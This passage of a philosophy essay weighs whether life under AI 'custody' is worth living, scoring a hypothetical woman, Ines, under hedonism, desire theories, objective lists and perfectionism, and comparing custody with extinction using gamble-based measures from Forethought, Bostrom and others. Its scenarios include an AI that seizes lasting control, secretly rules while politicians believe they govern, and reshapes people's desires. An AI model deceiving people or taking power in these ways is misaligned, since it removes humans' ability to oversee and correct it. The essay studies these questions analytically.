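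In concealed custody, Ines's belief that humans govern is false but reasonable, because the AI supplies convincing evidence. Kagan can count this false belief as bad for her, but Hurka can't. If the AI left obvious clues and she ignored them, Hurka would count the belief as bad for her too. On Hurka's view, a careless deception could therefore be worse for her than a perfect one, which is odd if the problem is that the AI deceives her.

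Traditional perfectionists can't explain why anything is positively bad, because on their view the worst a person can do is not use her capacities at all, which has zero value. In *Failure*, Bradford tries to solve this problem by drawing on her view that some capacities, such as theoretical reason, have built-in goals. If someone weighs the evidence well but reaches a false belief, her capacity has produced the wrong kind of result. Bradford calls such a capacity "malfilled" rather than merely unfulfilled, and thinks this is bad in itself. On this account, Ines's careful but mistaken thinking about who governs is positively bad for her in one respect.

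Bradford explains failure in a similar way. People often aim at one thing *rather than* another. Henry, a first-time marathon runner, aims to run the whole course rather than stop and walk. If he walks, he does what he was aiming to avoid, so he fails. If a tornado makes the officials cancel the race, he neither succeeds nor fails, and only misses out on something good.

For people who have given up on politics, open custody is like the cancelled race. But if Renata, the former councillor, campaigns for humans to make the laws, her campaign fails, because the AI still makes them. Concealed custody causes many such failures without anyone noticing, because politicians who think they are making the laws are carrying out the AI's decisions.

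Even so, failing may be better for Renata than not trying. Bradford is inclined to think most of the value lies in the effort. If Renata's work on the campaign is worth 10 points and the campaign's failure is worth −3, she is 7 points better off for having campaigned. Bradford also describes a view on which effort itself becomes bad when it ends in what the person was trying to avoid. The same work would then be worth −10, and Renata would do worse the harder she tried. Bradford admits this view may go against perfectionism and intuition.

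Kauppinen proposes that a failure is positively bad for someone if, setting consequences aside, she would have been better off not trying. He suggests that this is so when she had no good reason for either her goal or her means. Renata's campaign is hopeless, so her means are poor, but she has good reason to want self-government. By this standard, the campaign's futility isn't positively bad for her.

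### Autonomy and subjection

Mathison argues that autonomy has no bad opposite. A person can feel neither pleasure nor pain, but losing autonomy is the same thing as coming under outside control. Rating full autonomy at 100 and none at 0 doesn't settle how good or bad each is. The value might run from +100 to 0, from 0 to −100, or from +50 to −50.

To choose between these scales, Mathison considers people who are happy but have little autonomy, such as the Epsilons in *Brave New World* and the hero of the film *The Truman Show*, who doesn't know that his town is a television set. He thinks their lives are still worth living. He admits that this doesn't prove his view, since their lack of autonomy could still be a small bad that is outweighed, but it does suggest that it isn't a large one. Truman is a useful comparison for concealed custody, though he is worse off than Ines in one way, because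 the people around him are actors.

Mathison suspects that people judge such lives too harshly because they confuse what is bad for someone with what is wrong. An addict and a victim of manipulation may lose the same amount of control, but only the victim has suffered a wrong. He thinks the loss affects both people's wellbeing equally.

Someone who thinks subjection is bad can reply that, unlike a lack of autonomy, it is a relationship, and there is a neutral state between having good relationships and having bad ones. A hermit, for example, has neither friends nor enemies, and neither equals nor a master. If being someone's equal is good in itself, as friendship may be, then living under a master could be bad in itself, as having an enemy may be. This is the most plausible way to count open custody as positively bad for Ines even if she doesn't mind it. But it gives no reason to think custody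 is very bad for her, and few people would advise her to give up her family and become a hermit to escape it.

### Wanting a say and hating to have a ruler

Desire theorists can count frustrated desire as bad for a person. Kagan objects that someone who wants something and doesn't get it has only missed a good. Heathwood replies by comparing two cloudy days, one when you don't care whether it is sunny and one when you want sun. The first day is neutral for you and the second seems worse, so the second must contain something bad. Similarly, Ines, who wants a say, seems worse off in that respect than her granddaughter Pilar, who doesn't care.

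However, Heathwood tentatively concludes that what is bad is getting something we are averse to. He imagines that you hear a rumour on a train that the company will hand out free beer. You would love one, but you aren't at all disappointed when the rumour proves false. It is hard to say whether wanting the beer has made you worse off. Heathwood finds the reverse case clearer. He dislikes feeling his shirt tag against his neck, but when he can't feel it, disliking it doesn't make him better off than if he didn't care. If avoiding what we dislike isn't a positive good, missing what we would like may not be a positive bad.

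In *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, Pallies (2025) illustrates how the two attitudes can differ using two violinists, Newbie and Diva, who play at a party and never learn whether the guests are listening. Newbie would be delighted to have their attention but expects to be ignored. Diva takes their attention for granted and hates to be ignored. If the guests listen, that is very good for Newbie and makes little difference to Diva, but if they don't, it is very bad for Diva and makes little difference to Newbie.

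People who grew up governing themselves may be like Diva. They rarely took pleasure in having a say, but they hate living under a ruler. Pilar may be more like Newbie. If she reads history and starts to think that self-government sounds wonderful, she won't necessarily resent living without it. Her score fell from 36 to 30 when she came to want a say, because frustration was counted as bad, but it stays at 36 if aversion is the only thing that counts as bad.

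An intense, lasting aversion could in principle outweigh any amount of comfort. Suppose one of Ines's neighbours gets 36 points from the rest of his life, but his hatred of having a ruler subtracts 40. His total is −4, so his life is not worth living. To produce this result, the hatred must outweigh his family, his work and all his pleasures combined over his whole life. It also gives the AI a strong argument for reshaping him, because removing the hatred would raise his score to 36.

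### One life scored twice

The table shows scores for Ines's life in concealed custody, which combines subjection, deception and futility. The numbers are invented, and zero is the neutral level. In the middle column her losses count as absences of good, and in the last column each counts as a bad equal in size to the good she lost.

| | Free future | Losses as absences | Losses as bads |
|---|---|---|---|
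| Loving relationships | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Pleasure | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Boats, choir and learning | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Running her private life | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| A say in the laws | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| Knowing who governs | +3 | 0 | −3 |
| Success in politics | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Illness, grief and other pain | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| **Total** | **28** | **20** | **12** |
| **Total if every bad counts double** | **24** | **16** | **0** |

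Treating the losses as bads doubles the gap between the two futures, from 8 points to 16, but leaves Ines well above zero. To bring her down to zero, a theorist also has to give bads extra weight:

score = goods − weight × bads

Ines's goods come to 24 and her bads to 12, so her score reaches zero when bads are given a weight of 2. The free life has 32 points of goods and 4 of bads, so its score reaches zero only at a weight of 8. At any weight between 2 and 8, her life would score below zero while the free life would still score above it. In open custody Ines knows who governs, so even if losses count as bads and bads have a weight of 2, she would score 27 − 2 × 9 = 9.

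Philosophers have not settled whether bads deserve extra weight. In *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, Woodard considers whether equal quantities of good and bad contribute equally to how well a life goes, and Mathison argues that pain is a greater bad than equally intense pleasure is a good. The case for extra weight is strongest for pain, because of how awful it feels. It is much harder to justify giving double weight to a false belief about parliament that never troubles Ines. If only her pain counts double, she scores 8.

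### Views that condemn free lives too

Some philosophers deny that goods can ever make up for bads. *Minimalist views of wellbeing* (Ajantaival, 2023) describes minimalist views, on which nothing is good for people except by preventing or relieving something bad. On these views, the best possible life is completely untroubled, and its wellbeing is zero. Ajantaival argues that the usual views have the hard-to-accept implication that a life with long periods of unbearable agony is better than an untroubled one if it also contains enough happiness. But minimalism implies something equally hard to accept, that a long and happy life with one headache is worse for someone than a permanent coma.

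Under minimalism, Ines scores below zero even in the free future, so custody isn't the reason. If only pain counts, she scores −4 in both futures. If false beliefs, unfulfilled projects and a lack of autonomy are also bad, as they can be on the minimalist version of an objective list, she scores −4 in the free future and −12 in concealed custody.

Minimalism may even favour reshaped custody. Under Christoph Fehige's antifrustrationism, frustrated preferences count against a life and satisfied ones add nothing. With the earlier weights for Ines's desires, open custody scores −6, while the free future and reshaped custody both score 0.

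A less extreme view is that nothing can make up for suffering as severe as torture. Ines never suffers anything like that, so this view doesn't imply that her life is not worth living.

The philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage. He also argues that people think their lives are much better than they are, because they tend towards optimism and get used to hardship. If he is right, Ines's life was not worth starting in either future. But Benatar sets a different standard for whether a life is worth *continuing*, and someone as comfortable as Ines could easily meet it. Bronski (2025) finds some arguments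 for pessimism more plausible than many philosophers suppose, but rejects them because subjective goods, objective goods and a life's shape as a story all give it value. Ines has plenty of both kinds of good under custody.

A theorist could instead set the neutral level so high that only people who govern themselves can reach it. This would place most people in history below it, since they had no say in their laws, and they also had far fewer comforts than Ines. The neutral level could also be lower than people suppose. *The Neutrality of Life* discusses the view that being alive is itself a welfare good, which would add something to Ines's score in every version of custody.

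### Whether there are levels at all

All these scores assume that a life has a level of wellbeing. Bramble, in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, denies that people have levels of wellbeing at particular moments or during periods of their lives, and thinks only whole lives go well or badly. On this view, if the AI took over when Ines was thirty, it would be a mistake to ask whether her forties were below zero, though we could still ask about her life as a whole.

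A more thorough sceptic would say that even whole lives have no levels of wellbeing and can only be compared with each other. An event can be bad for Ines by making her life worse than it would otherwise have been, but as Brown notes, a whole life has no such baseline. On this view, the free future can still be better for her than custody, but it makes no sense to ask whether either life is above zero. The sceptic could compare both with a permanent coma, but would not treat the coma as a natural zero.

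### What it takes to rank such a life no higher than no life

If an empty life, like that coma, scores zero, the table shows one way to rank Ines's life no higher. A theory can count subjection, deception or futility as positive bads that weigh enough to cancel her marriage, her daughters, her choir and her pleasures. Desire theorists can do this for someone who hates having a ruler more than he likes everything else in his life, but not for someone who rarely thinks about being ruled.

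The other way is to make self-government a condition of every other good. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka defends such a condition, writing that "My life only goes better if I am leading it from the inside". If Ines failed to meet the condition, her goods would count for nothing but her ordinary pains would still count, so she would score −4. Mathison thinks this is too strong even for managed custody. A patient whose doctor treats him without his consent loses a choice but still benefits from getting well.

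Kymlicka's condition also doesn't rule out open custody, because Ines still runs her private life by her own values. To condemn open custody, a theorist would have to say that nothing is good for a person while someone else has unchecked power over her. That would imply that the love between enslaved parents and their children did nothing to improve their lives.

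## How far the comparison with extinction depends on the theory

On almost every theory, Ines's life is worth living, but some writers think a future full of lives like hers would be nearly as bad as human extinction. Both claims can be true, because how we judge a whole future also depends on how many people it contains and whose interests count.

### Measuring a future by a gamble

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses gambles to make such comparisons precise. It scores extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach at 1. Another future scores 0.5 if getting it for certain is as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction.

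To score custody, we can use the free future in place of the best one. Custody has the value *p* if guaranteed custody is as good as a gamble with a chance *p* of the free future and extinction otherwise. Custody is nearly as bad as extinction if *p* is close to 0. Forethought calls a future "near-best" if it scores above 0.9, so 0.1 is a reasonable cut-off for "close to 0".

The result depends on what people would do with their freedom. If the free future scores 0.2 on Forethought's scale and custody scores 0.1, *p* is 0.5, because a 50% chance of 0.2 is worth 0.1. Someone who expects free people to waste most of their opportunities should therefore give custody a higher *p*.

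A second essay, Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), applies the measure to a strong world government that would remove a 1% risk that terrorists cause extinction, but would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. Having the government is worth 0.95 and doing without it is worth 0.99, so accepting the risk is better. An AI that offered perfect safety in return for permanent control would present the same kind of choice.

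### Who compares custody with extinction

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012) counts as an existential catastrophe not only extinction but anything else that permanently and drastically destroys the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. One such catastrophe is "flawed realisation", in which humanity develops mature technology in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Custody is irremediable by definition, but it is dismal in Bostrom's sense only if it realises no more than a small part of the value that was possible. So we can't use his definition to decide whether custody is an existential catastrophe until we know something like *p*.

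Forethought gives the example of an AI that takes power from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves humans much as humans have conserved giant pandas. This shows that survival alone isn't enough to avoid an existential catastrophe, but since the example assumes that the future has almost no value, it doesn't show that custody itself is an existential catastrophe.

In *Levels of Doom*, Nesov separates extinction, disempowerment and "eutopia", a very good future, because people use "doom" for either of the first two. Someone who argues that AI threatens extinction may be told that AI will probably keep people alive, and someone who argues for eutopia may be told that disempowerment would be about as good. Nesov regards disempowerment as a serious loss in its own right. In Nesov's view, a good future gives people the resources and freedom to become far more capable,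 with no fixed limit on how much they can matter. An AI that let a few people grow, but only into ornamental roles, would still withhold that future.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that most of the unlikely scenarios in which humans survive would also be catastrophically bad.

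*The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Dung 2024) predicts that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objected in an online comment that "disempowerment" covers two very different outcomes. In one, humans receive less than 1% of world income but have a high standard of living, and AIs generally treat them well. In the other, AIs keep humans poor and oppressed. Barnett considers the first outcome "OK" and thinks it is roughly what will happen by default. Dung replied that the term mainly referred to oppression or extinction in the paper, but that both of Barnett's outcomes would be significant.

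Barnett makes a fuller case in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, which compares humans to landowning aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution. The aristocracy lost its dominance, but many aristocrats grew richer, since most of the new wealth didn't come at their expense. The comparison works well for living standards but less well for custody, because Barnett describes a peaceful transition in which humans and AIs share power. He excludes cases where AIs subvert politics so completely that humans lose all their rights. The AI in Ines's world shares no power, so someone could accept Barnett's argument and still object to custody.

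### Counting only people now alive

Let *q* be the quality of a life in custody relative to a free one, measured from the neutral level. If *q* is 0.9, Ines has nine-tenths of the wellbeing she would have had in the free future. If only people now alive count, and they live as long in either future, *p* roughly equals *q*, because the number of people cancels out. How bad custody is then depends on the theory of wellbeing.

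The values of *q* below are illustrative. Most are the invented custody scores used earlier divided by the matching scores for the free future. The managed-custody figures for hedonism, perfectionism and the capability approach are new and also invented.

| Theory | *q* in open custody | *q* in managed custody |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism, if Ines doesn't mind having no say | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Desire theory, all desires | 0.71 | 0.38 |
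| Value fulfilment, for Marek | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Value fulfilment, for Renata | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| Objective list, autonomy as options and authorship | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Objective list, autonomy as freedom from another's will | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Perfectionism, no weight for pleasure | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Capability approach, average of ten capabilities | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Open custody is far better than extinction in most rows, except for Renata, who valued self-government above everything else. In a town with nine people like Marek for every one like her, the average loss is much smaller, and *p* is about 0.85. A theorist could still get *p* = 0 for everyone by counting freedom from another's will as a good and multiplying the goods together, but this has the implausible consequences discussed earlier.

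The gamble is also a check on the weights. A desire theorist who accepts the figure of 0.71 must say that open custody is no better for Ines than a 71% chance of the free future and a 29% chance that everyone dies. Few people would risk their daughters' lives at those odds to regain a say in the laws, so the weight of 6 for self-government may have been too high.

It may also mean that people dread extinction for reasons the simple calculation leaves out. Bostrom points out that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences. On a desire theory that counts frustration as bad, extinction can therefore be worse than neutral for people who die in it. The general formula is:

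*p* = (custody − extinction) ÷ (free future − extinction)

If extinction scores −9 for Ines because it frustrates her wish for her family to live, *p* rises from 0.71 to (30 + 9) ÷ (42 + 9) = 0.76. A dislike of dying can also distort answers. In informal polls by Forethought, people generally refused a 50–50 gamble between death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, but Forethought warns that this might reflect a wish not to die.

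When *q* is above 1, custody is better for people than the free future, so no gamble between the free future and extinction is as good as custody. We instead have to find the gamble between custody and extinction that is as good as the free future. If *q* is 1.04, that gamble is a 96% chance of custody and a 4% chance of extinction.

When *q* is below 0, custody is worse for the person than extinction, as managed custody is for Renata. If her only alternative to extinction were a gamble between managed custody and the free future, the gamble would be worthwhile for her only if the chance of the free future were at least 29%, since 0.29 × 1 + 0.71 × (−0.40) is about 0.

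### How long the lives last

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also counts only people now alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, it still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

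Bostrom's calculation also applies to custody, though he isn't writing about it. If life under custody were only as good as life today but lasted 1,400 years, it would contain 35 times as much wellbeing as people's remaining 40 years. By this count, custody would be much better than the present, even if the free future would be better still.

He also gives a formula for lives of different quality, which we can adapt to find the greatest risk of extinction worth taking to exchange custody for the free future:

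acceptable risk = 1 − *q* × (yearly death rate in the free future ÷ yearly death rate in custody)

With *q* at 0.71 and equal death rates, the highest risk worth taking is 29%, as before. If free people died at one and a half times the rate of people without control, perhaps because they were slower to ban dangerous technologies, the result would be slightly below zero, so no risk would be worth taking.

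Differences in lifespan could also favour the free future. Bostrom argued in 2012 that once people can repair their bodies indefinitely or run as software, the amount of life available to them is proportional to the physical resources they control. Forethought estimates that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, or more than two for each of the eight billion people alive today, though other estimates are several times lower. Ines could then live vastly longer in the free future than on the small allowance of resources an AI might give her, and *p* could be tiny even without counting future generations. How much this matters depends on the theory. On Bentham's sum, every extra year adds value, whereas on Bramble's hedonism, years that only repeat earlier pleasures add little.

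Haggstrom observes in *Full speed ahead* that the focus on people alive today is very unlike Bostrom's earlier work, which emphasised the huge numbers of people who might live in the far future. In the 2012 paper, a delay of several million years before humanity starts using the universe well counts as brief, whereas in the 2026 paper a delay of a few decades matters a great deal because most people now alive would die during it.

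### Counting everyone who might ever live

Suppose instead that every future life counts in proportion to its wellbeing. Let *s* be the share of the free future's population and resources that humans keep under custody. If the free future contains *N* lives worth 1 each, custody contains *sN* lives worth *q* each, so:

*p* = (*sN* × *q*) ÷ *N* = *s* × *q*

Bostrom's estimates give a rough idea of how small *s* could be. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it will have room for at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. One of his lower bounds for the accessible universe is 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or about 10³² lives of a hundred years each. If custody confines humans to Earth and free humans would settle everywhere they could, *s* is 10¹⁶ ÷ 10³² = 10⁻¹⁶.

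| What humans keep | *s* | *p* if *q* = 0.10 | *p* if *q* = 0.71 | *p* if *q* = 1.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as in the free future | 1 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 1.04 |
| One hundredth | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0071 | 0.0104 |
| One galaxy out of 20 billion | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Earth alone | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.04 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the last row, the choice of theory changes *p* by a factor of about ten, while the small *s* reduces *p* by a factor of ten thousand trillion. So even a hedonist who thinks Ines is slightly better off under custody has to judge this future almost as bad as extinction. If *q* is negative, a small *s* also reduces the harm, because fewer people live bad lives.

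According to Redwood Research, keeping humans alive only as uploads (minds running on computers) might take about a trillionth of the AIs' resources.

But a lack of control doesn't in itself make *s* small. An AI that cared enough about humans could fill the galaxies with lives like Ines's. *s* would then be 1, and *p* would equal *q*. Free people might also vote to leave other star systems alone. Forethought notes that some environmentalists would want most of the accessible universe to remain a nature reserve. If free people would have stayed on Earth, *s* is also 1 for custody on Earth. Most of the loss in the last row of the table therefore comes from the number of lives, and a theory of wellbeing doesn't determine how many people there ought to be.

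Critical-level views, which Forethought also describes, count a life as improving the world only by the amount its wellbeing exceeds some positive level. If that level is a fraction *c* of a free life's wellbeing, the formula becomes:

*p* = *s* × (*q* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

When *c* is 0.8, an objective-list theorist who gives open custody a *q* of 0.94 gets *p* = 0.7*s*, while a desire theorist who gives it 0.71 gets *p* = −0.45*s*. The desire theorist would have to say that extra lives like Ines's make the world worse, although they are good for the people living them. At this value of *c*, the theory of wellbeing determines whether custody is better or worse than extinction, but the difference is small if *s* is tiny.

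### When extra lives add less and less

Many people will doubt that the number of lives matters so much. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives. Intuitively, it reports, no possible future seems good enough to justify giving up the certainty of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of extinction. But if value grows in proportion to the number of lives, futures that good are easy to describe.

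A bounded view avoids this by setting an upper limit on how good a future can be. One version adds up everyone's wellbeing and applies a curve such as the function tanh, which rises almost in a straight line at first and then levels off just below 1:

value = tanh(total wellbeing ÷ *K*)

The number *K* determines how soon extra wellbeing stops adding much. One unit of wellbeing is a solar system full of people living as well as they would in the free future. A free humanity that settled all the roughly 10²² star systems within reach would score almost exactly 1. If humans under custody fill one solar system, their total wellbeing is *q*, and *p* is about tanh(*q* ÷ *K*).

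| | *p* if *q* = 0.10 | *p* if *q* = 0.38 | *p* if *q* = 0.71 | *p* if *q* = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit nearly reached with a fraction of a solar system (*K* = 0.1) | 0.76 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Limit nearly reached with a few solar systems (*K* = 1) | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Limit nearly reached with millions of solar systems (*K* = 1,000,000) | 0.0000001 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000007 | 0.0000009 |

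The theory of wellbeing matters most in the middle row. In the top row, one solar system contains so many people that even poor lives bring the future close to the limit. In the bottom row, one solar system adds so little that the result is almost the same as it would be without a limit.

Forethought raises two problems for bounded views. The first is that the limit might apply to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of aliens. Humanity could then change the total only slightly, and because any short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight, *p* would again be about *s* × *q*. The middle row therefore holds only if the limit applies to the difference that humanity itself makes.

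The other problem arises when a future contains bad things as well as good ones. Suppose we apply the curve to the goods and the bads separately, with *K* at 1. A free civilisation in which one part in 10²² is bad has a solar system's worth of bads, so it scores about 1 − 0.76 = 0.24. If custody has a *q* of 0.71 and no serious bads, it scores 0.61, more than twice as much. It is hard to believe that one bad solar system could matter so much in a civilisation of that size. Adding goods and bads together before applying the curve avoids this result, but then a tiny change in their balance can turn a future no better than extinction into a near-best one.

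### Happiness machines

Theories of wellbeing agree in most ordinary cases partly because, as Forethought points out, money, health and education are useful on any theory, and friendship and knowledge also tend to make people happier. A technologically advanced civilisation could design new kinds of beings that have some of these goods without the others, such as "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth.

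Suppose the resources that support one life like Ines's could support 1,000 happiness machines, each with as much pleasure as she has. A hedonist would value the machines as much as 1,000 lives like hers. An objective-list theorist who multiplies goods together would give them no value, because they have no knowledge, relationships, autonomy or achievement. The theories disagreed much less about Ines, because she has a normal human mixture of goods.

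On an objective-list theory, a future of happiness machines can have a lot of value if the goods simply add up. With Ines's earlier scores, each machine gets 8 for pleasure and 0 for the other four goods, an average of 1.6 compared with her 7.2 in the free future, so a thousand machines are worth about 222 lives like hers. Forethought suggests that an objective-list theorist might see such a future as losing almost everything of value, but a theorist who wants to reject the machines has to say that pleasure is worth little on its own.

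Desire theories have their own difficulty, because engineers might create a being that wants its life far more intensely than anyone today wants anything. Forethought asks whether that being would gain far more than we do from getting what it wants, or whether a given amount of satisfaction would count for less in its case. Objective-list theorists similarly have to work out how much better the deepest possible appreciation of beauty would be than an ordinary person's enjoyment of a sunset.

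This makes custody riskier than Ines's comfortable life suggests. An AI that wrongly accepted hedonism might replace later generations with happiness machines, while one that accepted an objective-list theory might refuse to create the machines even if happiness was all that mattered. People in the free future could make the same mistakes, but they could also change their minds, whereas under custody only the AI could correct a mistake.

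### Uncertainty between theories

Most people have some doubt about which theory is right. For someone deciding only about people now alive, a weighted average is a reasonable start. Suppose she gives a 20% probability to hedonism, 30% to a desire theory, 30% to an objective list with autonomy as options and authorship, and 20% to a list with freedom from another's will. Using the values for open custody:

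0.2 × 1.04 + 0.3 × 0.71 + 0.3 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.78 ≈ 0.86

She should then accept up to about a 14% risk of extinction to get the free future instead. This assumes that the free future is equally valuable on every theory, which is convenient but hard to justify, because hedonists and objective-list theorists have no common unit for measuring how good a life is.

The assumption matters far more when someone is unsure whose lives count. Suppose she is split evenly between counting only people now alive and counting every future life in proportion, with a *q* of 0.7 and an *s* of 10⁻¹⁶. If the free future is worth 1 on both views, the average *p* is about 0.35. If instead one free life has the same value on both views, the second view has about 10²² times as much at stake, because there are roughly 10¹⁰ people now alive and 10³² possible future lives. The second view then almost entirely determines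 the average, and *p* falls to about 0.7 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Forethought argues against setting the value of extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on every view. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe humanity can affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under that method, the discovery would have left views with no upper limit on value with less than a billionth of their previous influence over everyday choices, which Forethought finds absurd. Yet the alternative can let a tiny probability of an enormous future override everything else. Forethought doesn't endorse a single method, though it thinks the fairest ones give more influence to views with no upper limit.

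Reporting at least two figures is therefore better than combining them into one. For people now alive, open custody is probably much closer to the free future than to extinction. For the future as a whole, it may be almost as bad as extinction if humans keep only a tiny share and additional lives matter in proportion.

Some choices make sense without settling which theory of wellbeing is right. Bostrom thinks that if we are deeply uncertain about what is valuable, we should preserve and improve our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. This is a strong reason to avoid custody even for someone who thinks that self-government adds nothing to wellbeing, because custody permanently removes humanity's chance to correct a mistake. Forethought proposes postponing irreversible decisions, for example by including reauthorisation clauses in major treaties. But extinction also removes the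 chance to correct mistakes, so this argument doesn't justify recklessly risking extinction to avoid custody.

### The welfare of the AIs

So far the sum has treated the resources that humans lose as worthless. If AIs use them to live good lives, that may be a large mistake. Barnett leans towards preference utilitarianism, which holds that a being matters morally if it has meaningful preferences, whatever it is made of. He expects advanced AIs to have complex preferences and probably conscious experiences, so a future run by AIs could be very valuable even with few humans in it.

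In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing AI systems may have wellbeing. They discuss "language agents", which combine a language model with a memory and a way of making plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent had the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party. It invited all the residents and asked what they would like to do at the party. On theories that define desires by how an agent tends to act, the agent wanted the party to happen, so a desire theorist could say that the party was good for it. If desires require a tendency to feel pleasure, an AI without conscious experience has none. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't claim to have proved that AIs have wellbeing, but they think the possibility is serious enough to change how people treat AIs.

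Whether this changes *p* depends on how extinction happens. Suppose that the lives of AIs under custody are worth half as much as all the human lives in the free future, and that the free future contains no AIs with wellbeing. If humans die in a pandemic that leaves no AIs behind, extinction scores 0, custody scores about 0.5, and *p* is about 0.5. If an AI kills everyone and the same AIs then flourish, extinction also scores 0.5. Using the earlier formula:

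*p* = (0.5 + *s* × *q* − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 × *s* × *q*

When *s* is tiny, custody is still only slightly better than extinction by AI, but each now has half the value of the free future. Anyone who counts AI welfare should therefore say which kind of extinction they mean. Forethought partly does this by defining extinction as humans dying out without a morally valuable successor. Bostrom similarly defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, so on his definition custody might not be an existential catastrophe if the AIs realised much of the possible value.

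The free future may also contain AIs that people treat badly. Forethought warns that if people own digital beings, those beings could be much worse off than they might have been. A large enough population of miserable AIs could make the free future worse than custody, however well free humans lived.

None of this affects how well Ines's own life goes. But if AIs control nearly all the resources, most of the value of the future depends on whether their lives are good for them, and the theories disagree about that too. A desire theorist might count trillions of AIs as flourishing, while a hedonist who doubts that AIs feel anything would count none.
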